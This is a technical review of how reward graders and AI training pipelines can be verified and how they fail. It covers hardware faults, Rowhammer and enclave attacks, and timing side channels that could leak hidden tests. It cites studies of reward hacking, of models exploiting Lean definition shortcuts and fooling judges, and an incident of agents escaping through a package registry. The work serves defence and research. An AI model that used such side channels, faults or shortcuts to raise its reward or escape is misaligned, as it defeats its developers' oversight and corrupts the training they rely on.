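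*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) reports using AI to verify components of two widely used systems, Plonky3 and RISC Zero. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use RISC Zero as the reference for their design, so a flaw in RISC Zero could undermine any training proof built on it.

### Trusting only hashing, comparing and gating

The working draft keeps the trusted part small in a different way, for a hypothetical agreement between two rival states that don't trust each other's chips. Small trusted devices do the simple jobs of hashing network traffic, comparing results, and controlling what information may leave the auditing area, while untrusted processors do the heavy computation.

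To check a result, the trusted device sends the inputs to a fast processor but withholds the operator's claimed output so that the processor cannot copy it. The processor repeats the calculation, and the trusted device compares the two outputs. Each side runs its own equipment, and a verdict leaves the area only if both sides' results agree.

The draft cites TrustGuard as a precedent for such a small device. This research prototype checks a processor's work before releasing its output, and its checking hardware takes only 3,543 lines of design code. But nobody has built the full system. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies for verifying AI agreements "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

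One commenter on the draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that exact replay requires every library, communication routine and data loader to behave identically each time, and that any update can break this. If monitored machines become slow and inflexible, developers have a reason to move their work elsewhere. The author replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training.

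Measurements in the zero-knowledge proposal suggest that the overhead of exact repeatability depends heavily on the set-up. It added 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors, but the backward pass through the model's attention layers becomes 23% to 82% slower. When developers split individual layers across processors, the deterministic settings can also cut communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%, so the objection is strongest for the largest runs.

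The commenter also argued that checking only a sample of training steps can't save much work, because each step depends on the previous one. AFTUNE is a counterexample, since it saves enough intermediate data to rerun one block without rerunning the earlier ones, though this takes considerable storage.

False alarms are harder to deal with. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hardware would silently corrupt between 100 and 1,000 calculations in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A single value corrupted by hardware looks the same as one changed deliberately, so a dishonest operator could blame tampering on the hardware.

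### When the model is the distrusted party

These methods mostly guard against the company or state that runs the training. Another commenter asked what happens when the operator is honest but the model is adversarial, and pointed out that a model acting through permitted channels would leave records that pass every check. The draft covers only human adversaries.

Tamper-evident logs carry over best to AI training. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found altered transcripts, and root hashes stored on another machine would expose any such change made after the hashes were sent there. This works only if code written by the model cannot reach the program that writes the log entries or the key that signs them, which again requires isolation.

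Replay is easier for an honest operator, who already has the weights and can use the same type of processor, on which Srivastava and colleagues got identical results every time. The operator needs neither rounding records nor zero-knowledge proofs. The operator can also repeat only the grading, which often takes much less compute than training, by sending the stored answers to a clean machine. This would reveal a score that someone changed after grading, or one that depended on changes to the original machine.

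Rerunning the grader on a clean machine would not reveal an answer that by itself causes the grader to give the wrong score, because the answer would cause the same error there. A separately written grader is more likely to catch the error, but only if it doesn't use the same tests.

The argument for checking small samples applies least well to AI training. Jin and colleagues rely partly on deterrence, because a company that is caught once loses its clients' trust. A model in training may not respond to that threat at all, and GRPO reinforces every false positive that the checks miss.

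The operator therefore has to choose the sample size based on how many wrong rewards the run can tolerate. According to the draft, if 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass the check, the operator can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all the records are false. In a run like Beam's, with more than 100 million attempts, 0.1% could still mean 100,000 wrong rewards. When grading takes little compute, repeating all of it is safer than sampling.

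## What do hardware faults and side channels leave open?

Repeating the grading on a clean machine helps only if that machine computes correctly. The proofs about seL4, CakeML and Candle also depend on this, because they show that the software meets its specification as long as the processor and memory behave as a formal model describes. If a memory cell changes value by itself, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that machine. The seL4 Foundation therefore assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it stays within its operating conditions.

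A fault that flips a single bit can change a reward from 0 to 1 if the calendar grader stores its score as a whole number.

Hardware can depart from the hardware model used in verification in four main ways: a manufacturing defect may occasionally produce a wrong result, a program may disturb memory it isn't allowed to change, a device may write to memory without going through the processor, or the chip's design may contain a mistake. Timing is a separate problem, because a machine that calculates correctly can still reveal secrets through how long it takes.

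### Chips that silently calculate wrongly

Silent data corruption is when a chip produces a wrong result without a crash or an error message. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, measured how common it is in Google's data centres. They estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that the manufacturers' tests missed, which is at least ten times the industry's target. They also estimate that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and newer generations were not clearly better.

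Testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines on one common server platform. Google found the others after deployment, mostly by investigating crashes and other suspicious events.

A defective chip can work correctly for weeks. Machine-learning accelerators that Google already knew to be defective produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. A cluster of 10,000 chips would contain about ten that cause silent corruption. If each failed at the median rate, the cluster would produce a wrong output every four or five days.

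Reports from real training runs suggest a similar scale. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a detection system, AEGIS, that found 18 incidents and 13 faulty graphics processors over 35 million processor-hours. At that rate, 10,000 processors would have one incident every eight days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 of one job's interruptions (5.5%) to numerical problems or silent corruption. That job ran on about 32,000 graphics processors.

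In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied how these errors affect a model. They trained the same models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent corruption. Their software gave exactly the same result on every healthy machine, so any difference on the withdrawn machines came from faulty hardware.

In a single training step, the errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its size. During pretraining, the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine, but the loss stayed nearly identical, so developers watching only the loss would not have noticed. Most of the fine-tuned models also performed about as well as the one from the healthy machine. On one machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the resulting model scored 0% on a question-answering test, compared with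 90.8% for the model from the healthy machine.

The most reliable defence is to repeat some of the work on another machine. Ma and colleagues tried a checksum test that needs less compute, but it missed errors and raised false alarms. They suggest using a spare machine to repeat a different machine's share of each training step and compare the gradients. AEGIS screens for suspicious results with a lightweight test and then verifies them, which slowed training by 0.86%.

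An isolated error of this kind does little harm in a grader. GRPO may reinforce one false positive, but the same answer will probably get the correct grade on another machine. The risk is greater if one defective chip grades many answers. Mitra and colleagues found that such chips fail repeatedly, though not every time they run the same program. Grading some answers again on different hardware would reveal these failures.

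### Memory that other programs can disturb

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row often enough, nearby rows can lose charge until some of their bits change. This effect, called Rowhammer, undermines memory isolation because the program changes data without writing to it, so the operating-system kernel has no forbidden write to block.

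Researchers discovered Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of it on a discrete graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000. The attack flipped only eight bits across the four memory banks tested, with the card's error correction switched off. But a single flipped bit was enough to reduce the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

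One bit can do so much damage because some of a weight's bits store an exponent. In a common 16-bit format, the weight 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110. Changing the first bit to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, so 0.5 becomes 32,768.

NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards, it can correct one wrong bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two, but if three are wrong, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error.

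Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that this protection was not enough. With error correction off, they flipped between about 73,000 and 378,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer experiments. They found 387 groups with two wrong bits and two groups with three.

The researchers could test error correction only on the A6000, because the other cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't offer it. With error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, each of which made the card unusable until a reset. Some errors also let an ordinary program gain full control of the host computer. Finding suitable errors took about four days, and using them to gain access to the computer's memory took less than two minutes.

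These results don't carry over directly to large training clusters. The four vulnerable cards use GDDR6 memory, while server processors such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Lin and colleagues caused no errors on the other cards they tried, including several newer ones and one with HBM. But that was the only HBM card they tested, and they used methods developed for GDDR6. Earlier experiments did produce Rowhammer errors in HBM2 chips outside a graphics card.

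According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, summarises the company's advice as combining error correction with limits on what the GPU can access in main memory, and monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets. Longer-term defences include stronger error-correcting codes and memory that counts how often programs access each row, but these require new hardware.

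### Devices that write to memory directly

Graphics cards, network cards and disks can read and write main memory without going through the processor. This direct memory access bypasses the hardware that seL4 uses to keep programs apart. Ordinary device drivers cannot break seL4's security, but a driver for a device with direct memory access can. The seL4 Foundation therefore requires developers to formally verify such drivers if they want the proofs to apply.

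The usual hardware defence is an input-output memory management unit, or IOMMU, which restricts each device to the parts of memory it needs. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) bypassed it in *GPUBreach*. They started with an ordinary program on an A6000 GPU with error correction off and used Rowhammer to gain control of all the card's memory. They then made the card change data in main memory that the card was allowed to write to and NVIDIA's driver trusted. The driver mishandled the altered data, which gave them full control of the computer even with the IOMMU on.

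The IOMMU worked as intended in this attack, because the card wrote only to permitted memory. The fix is for the driver to check data from the card as carefully as data from an untrusted program. According to OSG, NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover shown in GPUThor. "Limit" is the safer reading, since Lin and colleagues also succeeded with an IOMMU on by using a rare triple error.

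Lin and colleagues also used their control of the card's memory to change one instruction in a matrix library. This reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to 0% without altering the weights. A reward model depends on similar libraries, so checking a fingerprint of its weights would not reveal such a change.

An answer-key grader or a proof checker can avoid most of this risk by running on a machine without a graphics card. But if the task is to write code for graphics cards, the grader has to let submitted code use one, so the card, its memory and its driver become part of the trusted computing base.

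### Design errors and secure enclaves

AFTUNE's checks rely on a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor where it reruns samples of the training. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke several enclaves, some with software alone and others by attaching equipment to the computer.

AMD's enclave technology, SEV-SNP, protects virtual machines from whoever operates the host computer. The processor signs its attestations with a key that depends on a secret in the chip and on the version of its firmware, the built-in software that manages the enclave. In simplified form, the chip derives the value for each version from the value for the next newer one:

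k_(v−1) = H(k_v)

Here k_v is the value for version v, and H is a hash function. The chip starts from its root secret, k_255. Nobody can run H backwards, so an attacker who breaks old firmware should not be able to calculate the key for a newer version. This protection fails if the attacker obtains the root secret.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from an AMD EPYC processor of the Milan generation, the first to support SEV-SNP. They needed full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, but no physical access. They combined two design errors. The permanent start-up code mishandled encrypted firmware, and the designers had prevented programs from reading the secret but had not properly restricted writes to the fuses, the chip's one-time-programmable storage.

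With the root secret, an attacker can forge attestations for any firmware version. A firmware update cannot restore trust in that chip, because the keys for later versions depend on the same secret. People who rely on attestations could reject any from Milan processors, but this would also exclude honest operators. Newer processors also support SEV-SNP, and Shen and Qin demonstrated the complete attack only on Milan.

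Other attacks require physical access. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: TEE.fail*, placed a device between a memory module and the motherboard and modified the operating-system kernel. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of set-up. They extracted signing keys from a fully updated Intel server and used them to forge attestations. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting an attestation from a different computer, while their own work ran without protection. On a recent AMD processor, they extracted a signing key from software inside a protected virtual machine.

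These attacks worked because the processors' memory encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted bytes, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel has indicated that an update cannot fix this on current processors. Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise for their enclaves, so the practical defence is to accept attestations only from processors in known, physically secure places.

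Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) mentions two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, which appeared a month before TEE.fail. They worked only on machines with older DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail also works on current DDR5 memory.

A company can largely disregard physical attacks if it runs its own secure data centre and distrusts only its model. A state that wants to verify a rival's training has to account for them because the rival owns the machines, so enclaves are least reliable in the cases where outsiders most need them.

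### How a correct grader can leak the tests

Suppose the calendar grader runs 100 hidden tests in order, each taking a tenth of a second, stops at the first failure and reports only whether the function passed. A function that fails the third test gets a reward of 0 after 0.3 seconds, and one that fails the eightieth gets it after 8 seconds. Both rewards are correct, but an agent that can submit several versions can tell from the delay which one passed more tests before failing. With enough attempts, it could work out some of what the tests expect.

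A side channel leaks information through timing, power or shared hardware instead of through a program's outputs. The grader's developers can close the timing channel by always running all the tests and sending every result after the same delay.

Leaks through shared hardware are harder to prevent. A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. If the test runner and the submitted function take turns on one processor core, the runner can push some of the function's data out of the cache, which slows the function when it runs next. The function could learn something about the runner by timing itself, even though it cannot read the runner's memory.

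seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that its model of the hardware includes every path by which information can leak. The seL4 Foundation writes, "We know this not to be the case." The proof is still valid, but it covers only the paths in the model. The integrity and functional correctness proofs don't need this assumption, because learning a secret doesn't change the stored score or make seL4 depart from its specification.

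In tasks that reward speed, a submission could also improve its score by slowing down the reference solution, without altering any stored value. seL4's integrity proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers changes to data, not effects on another program's speed.

### Time protection

Researchers are extending seL4 to prevent timing leaks through shared processor state, which they call time protection. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that, for each piece of shared state, the operating system can either give each program its own part or reset the state before switching to another program. After a reset, it must also wait until a fixed time before starting the next program, because the duration of the reset could itself reveal information.

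The operating system can usually divide large caches outside the core by giving each program memory addresses that use different parts of the cache. On most processors, these parts are fixed in number and equal in size, which wastes memory.

Caches inside the core are too small to divide this way, so the operating system has to reset them. The same applies to other on-core features, such as the records the processor uses to predict what a program will do next.

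The main obstacle is that common processors lack suitable instructions. Qian Ge's 2019 thesis found that the x86 processor and both Arm processors it evaluated had no way to reset many of their on-core features. The x86 processor could not clear its smallest cache without clearing all the larger ones, which takes too long. None of the processors had a hardware mechanism for waiting until an exact time, although a software delay worked well in measurements.

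One software workaround is to fill a cache with known data instead of clearing it. But proving that this removes all earlier data would require an exact description of how the processor chooses what to replace. Manufacturers are unlikely to publish that description, whereas providing a simple reset instruction would reveal much less about their designs.

Sison's group and ETH Zürich now have a research platform with the missing features. It uses Cheshire, a design for the open RISC-V processor standard. One instruction resets all on-core state and waits until a set time. The largest cache can be divided into parts of different sizes, and the operating system can clear each part separately.

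The proof was still unfinished in 2026. Researchers had formalized the requirements in Isabelle and were adding them to seL4's existing proofs. They were also developing a version that lets programs communicate in one direction without leaking information in the other. A grader could use this to receive answers, but it would still need a controlled way to return results.

Even the finished proof will apply only to processors that meet its hardware requirements, so it won't protect graders on servers without suitable reset instructions. Developers of those graders can instead run the submitted function on one machine and send its results to a second machine, which stores the expected outputs and makes the comparison. The two machines would share no caches, and a fixed delay before each reply would hide how long the comparison took.

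### How far this has reached AI training

None of the studies cited here reports a model that raised its reward through a hardware fault or side channel. Silent data corruption occurs in large training runs by accident, and researchers carried out the Rowhammer, enclave and timing attacks. The threat is therefore inferred from the fact that such routes exist and that training reinforces whatever scores well.

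The routes require very different kinds of access.

| Route | Access needed | Who could have it in a reward pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the grader | Measuring how long replies or programs take | Submitted code, or an agent that submits repeatedly |
| Rowhammer on GDDR6 cards | Running programs on the card | Submitted code in tasks that use such a card |
| Forged attestation on AMD Milan | Full control of the host's software and firmware | The operator, or an intruder who has taken over the host |
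| TEE.fail | Equipment on the memory connection and a modified operating-system kernel | The operator or data-centre staff |

Timing leaks most resemble a flaw already common in training environments, the revealing feedback that Zarov and colleagues had to fix. A delay that depends on the tests is a weaker form of such feedback. A model that can observe the delay and submit another answer might learn to use it without any concept of a side channel.

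Rowhammer is much less likely to arise by chance. It requires a long series of precisely timed accesses to particular rows, and specialists needed days to prepare the attack on a card with error correction. GRPO can reinforce a method only after it has worked, and an ordinary answer has almost no chance of carrying out this attack by accident. An agent that deliberately looked for weaknesses would have better odds, especially if it had long sessions and could read the published research. The Hugging Face break-in showed that agents can already carry out complex attacks on infrastructure, though the published accounts cited here don't indicate that they used a hardware fault.

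## What remains when the code is proved to match its specification?

A grader can reward wrong answers even if the hardware works, no side channel leaks the tests, and someone has proved that the grader's code matches its specification. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains where the remaining risk lies and why a proof is still worth more than any number of passed tests.

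Their argument starts from the evidence that different claims need. To show that a program is unsafe, an attacker needs one input that makes it break a rule, and anyone can confirm this by running the program. To show that the program is safe, a defender has to rule out every input:

unsafe: Viol(P, x, s) is true for some input x and some number of steps s

safe: Viol(P, x, s) is false for every input x and every number of steps s

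Viol(P, x, s) means that program P, running on input x, breaks the rule within s steps. A computer can check any single case in finite time. Logicians call "some" claims Σ1 and "every" claims Π1, which is where the paper's title comes from.

For the calendar task, the rule might be that the grader never rewards a function that merges bookings incorrectly. One false positive would disprove this, but a million correctly graded functions wouldn't prove it, because the grader may misgrade the next one. By contrast, the claim that a theorem has a proof needs only one example, so a single checked proof establishes it. A failed search for a proof only wastes computing time. A failed search for an exploit is more dangerous, because developers may take it as evidence that the system is safe.

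Kang and Kim also prove that, however capable the model guiding the search is, a method that stops after a set number of attempts will find no flaws in infinitely many unsafe programs.

### Proving one program safe

Kang and Kim conclude that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. They derive this from a 1936 theorem of Alan Turing, which implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

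Developers may still be able to prove a particular grader safe, because they need a proof about only one program and can design that program to make the proof easier. The seL4 team did this, and used invariants so that a finite proof could cover runs of any length. Some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given theory, but a developer who can't find a proof can simplify the program and try again. Kang and Kim therefore recommend keeping the proof in mind from the start when designing systems that contain AI agents.

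Sometimes it is enough to check every possible input. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared two programs for explaining access decisions and found that they agreed on all 124,416 possible inputs. Most graders have more possible inputs than that.

The weakest part of Kang and Kim's account is that it treats assurance as all or nothing. Without a proof, a grader that has passed a million tests has the same status as one that has passed none. This standard is too strict for accidental errors, because testing a random sample of answers can put a likely upper bound on how often the grader fails on similar ones. The standard suits reinforcement learning better, because training moves the model away from the answers that developers sampled. The judge in Froger and colleagues' work was accurate on benchmark attempts, but a model in training still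 learned to fool it.

### Four places where the risk remains

According to Kang and Kim, a proof of safety applies to a running system only if four further conditions hold.

| Condition | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | It accepts something that isn't a proof | The soundness bugs that people found in Lean's kernel in 2026 |
| The theory is consistent | Its axioms contradict each other, so false statements have proofs | None known for Lean's logic |
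| The definitions are right | The formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended | A specification that leaves out a requirement |
| The model matches the deployed system | The real system can do something that the model cannot | Hardware faults, or an overlooked network connection |

Consistency is the least worrying of these assumptions. If a theory proved a false claim of safety, some input would make the program break the rule. Running the program on that input is a finite calculation, which the theory can reproduce, so the theory would also prove that the program is unsafe. A consistent theory cannot prove both. All proofs in the same theory share this assumption, and mathematicians have studied such theories for a century. Developers can guard against an unsound checker by keeping it small, verifying it or running several checkers.

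The other two conditions require people to compare a formal description with something outside it. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents escaped through a package registry, a server that supplies software. OpenAI had tested the registry only as a source of packages, but agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A proof that assumed the registry only supplied packages could have been valid without preventing the escape.

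Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, make a similar point about security proofs in general, with Rowhammer as an example. They think a proof is valuable partly because it lets evaluators ignore much of the code and concentrate on the assumptions. But it can be hard to work out what a proof guarantees. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

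### Where verified software has failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof of its protocol, the rules that keep the servers in agreement. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and simulating network and disk failures.

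| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tools accept an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that a single read would return a client's whole request |
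| Verified protocols | 0 | None, after more than eight months of searching |

The buggy parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted code. Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit for testing these parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They excluded bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so the study doesn't show that those are safer. In a reward pipeline, the corresponding code passes answers to the grader and scores to the trainer. The trainer that recorded a missing reward as 0 had a bug of this kind.

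A more recent example is lean-zip, the compression library whose tests exposed the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file smaller than one gigabyte returns the original:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy this theorem, so the project also has proofs about the compression method itself.

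*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip's code, with the proofs and documentation removed so that they wouldn't discourage it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code in 105,823,818 runs. Besides the flaw in the runtime, it found one in the part that reads archive files, which had no specification or proof. That flaw could make the program run out of memory. The remedy is to compare the size stated in an archive with the size of the actual file before reserving memory.

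In both cases, the bugs lay outside the proofs. Libcrux, Cryspen's cryptography library, is a more awkward case because its specification was wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reports two errors in Libcrux's specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers.

One error concerns rounding. ML-KEM expands a compressed number y of d bits by multiplying it by 3329/2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number:

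standard: (3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

Cryspen's specification: (3329 × y + 1664) / 2^d, rounded down

For d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software writes that the two disagree on every input for all five values of d that it lists. This slightly overstates a real error, because both give 0 for d = 11 and y = 0. The other error is a missing conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial.

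In both cases, the running code was correct, so it would have been impossible to prove that it matched the incorrect specification, and trying to do so would have exposed the errors. But the default build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. For the same reason, a false lemma (an intermediate claim in a proof) went undetected. It stated that certain 12-bit values fit into one bit, and the documentation listed its module as fully verified.

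Cryspen published its reply before this report, in response to earlier ones. Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code and that the known bugs were in unverified parts. Bhargavan also described libcrux as a young library with incomplete verification, said the company was making its documentation more precise, and acknowledged that researchers had twice found errors in the specifications of HACL*, an older verified library.

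Cryspen and Symbolic Software disagree about how much Cryspen checks. Bhargavan writes that every change must pass verification again, while Symbolic Software found no automated process that checked the slowest proofs. Their accounts are compatible, however, on where most bugs are. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, describes 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code.

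### Proofs of the wrong statement

A specification is easy to get wrong even for a small task. A specification for the calendar function might require that no two bookings in the output overlap. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this. Requiring the output to cover exactly the same minutes as the input excludes that function, but still allows one that splits every booking into one-minute pieces. Also requiring that no two bookings touch excludes this second function, but forces any correct function to merge back-to-back meetings, which the task's author may not want. At each stage, a model could submit a valid proof that its function meets the specification, and a flawless checker would accept the proof.

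Models do exploit definitions in this way. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a large group of AI agents working together got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted by using a shortcut in a definition instead of proving the intended result. Lean's list of axioms doesn't reveal such a shortcut, because the proof is complete and only the meaning of the statement has changed. In another study they cite, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs for using a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result, a cruder shortcut that the list does reveal.

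Comparator can catch a solver who changes a definition, but not a mistake by the task's author. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including statements that are true only because nothing meets their conditions. For example, "every whole number above 5 and below 3 is prime" is true because there are no such numbers. A model can prove such a statement without doing any of the intended mathematics, and GRPO would reinforce the proof.

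Developers who need many training tasks may have models write the formal statements. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested an agent that translated mathematical statements into Lean using search tools and Lean's error messages. Between 58% and 65% of its translations were accepted, compared with 20% to 33% for single attempts without these tools. The agent stops as soon as the statement compiles, and a judge checks its meaning only afterwards. Even with the tools, more than a third of the translations would be unsuitable for training, so a training pipeline needs a reliable way to find them.

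### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

Even a precise specification is usually a proxy for something else. Whoever wrote the calendar task wants working software, and the tests are a proxy for that. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked under what conditions improving a proxy reward can never reduce the true reward.

They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The value J of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies π and π′ in opposite orders:

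J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable. A higher proxy score means the robot cleans at least one more of the two counted rooms, so its true total can't fall even if it skips the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 points together.

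If the robot can choose at random, even the proxy with two rooms fails. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. Cleaning only the attic half the time and nothing the other half has a value of 0.5 on both, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy value. This case is closer to AI training, because language models normally sample their answers at random.

Skalse and colleagues proved two general theorems for environments with finitely many states and actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates them and corrects one:

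- **Large sets of policies.** Suppose the set includes some policy together with all the policies close enough to it. If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable on this set, and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank all the policies identically.
- **Finite sets of policies.** For any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and doesn't give them all the same value. The correction adds a condition: the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line.

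The result for large sets follows from the way rewards add up:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

A policy's total reward is the sum of its visit counts F(s, a), each weighted by R(s, a), the reward for action a in state s. If two reward functions weight the same counts differently, a small change in the counts can usually raise one total and lower the other. A large set of policies makes such a change possible.

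A single false positive is enough to make a grader hackable. Suppose the calendar grader is right about every program except one incorrect program, which it accepts. A model that writes correct functions 50% of the time and never writes that program gets an average reward of 0.5, which is also its true value. A model that writes correct functions 40% of the time and that program 20% of the time gets 0.6, although its true value is only 0.4. If the fault is in the tests, proving that the grader runs them correctly changes none of these numbers, because the grader is correctly implementing a wrong specification.

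Calling a proxy hackable means only that training on it could lower the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as too restrictive, because an unhackable proxy has to match the true reward up to scaling. Skalse and colleagues also describe their definitions as conservative. Training produces finitely many versions of a model, but the theorem for finite sets offers little practical help because nobody knows in advance which versions those will be.

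### What incomplete tests did in training

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a model against ordinary incomplete tests, an experiment that Rajan's audit had proposed as the next step. Such tests accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors don't average out as random ones tend to. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang kept everything else the same and ran each version five times, for 400 steps each.

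Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This check took little compute and predicted well which tasks would produce false positives in training (a rank correlation of 0.80). The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded false positives and confirmed that the code was wrong in about 48% of them. Some of the others reflected quirks of the test suites, so the larger set wasn't a perfect standard.

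Despite this, the two versions did almost equally well on new tasks. The model trained with the larger set scored 0.20 points higher, and the upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, within the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and their share of the rewards didn't grow during training. GRPO therefore seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for weak tests.

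This is reassuring only for small models and short runs. Zarov and colleagues trained a much larger model, which found and used many flaws, often by acting on its environment. Zhang's tasks didn't allow such actions.

### Which wrong specifications do harm

Zhang had to judge the results with other tests, which were also imperfect. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using a task for which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A written policy allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model must explain each decision by citing the features that mattered. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of features, a program can work out exactly which features mattered.

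The true reward mainly combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of a sufficient set of features that the model cites:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose three features determine a decision and the model cites eight, including those three. Precision is 3/8, recall is 1, and F1 is about 0.55. A grader that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision would give the model full marks.

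The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact reward and with seven kinds of imperfect grader. The model's starting true score was 0.731. Two scores for the same grader in the table come from two runs.

| Grader | True score after training | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838 and 0.905 | Better explanations |
| Outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 | Little or no harm |
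| Language-model judge | 0.865 | Little or no harm |
| Similar features treated as one | 0.844 and 0.806 | Little harm |
| Random errors in reading 5% of features | 0.821 | Slightly slower learning |
| Random errors in reading 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 | Worse explanations |
| Random errors in reading 30% of features | 0.641 | Worse explanations |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | No learning signal in 137 of 150 steps |
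| Recall without precision | 0.692 | Extra citations |
| Sufficiency only | 0.667 and 0.639 | Extra citations |

The sufficiency grader followed its rule exactly. In one run, it gave the model an average score of 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667. Even if its code had been proved to match its specification, training with it would still have taught the model to cite irrelevant features.

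The accuracy of a grader's scores mattered less than whether it ranked answers correctly. The judge and the outdated policy often gave the wrong score but usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. GRPO compares answers within a group, so it can tolerate an error that shifts all the scores equally. In a test before training, the sufficiency grader gave the worse of two explanations a higher score 21% of the time. At the same rate of ranking errors, graders that overestimated quality did more harm than those that underestimated it, because the model could learn the behaviour they overvalued.

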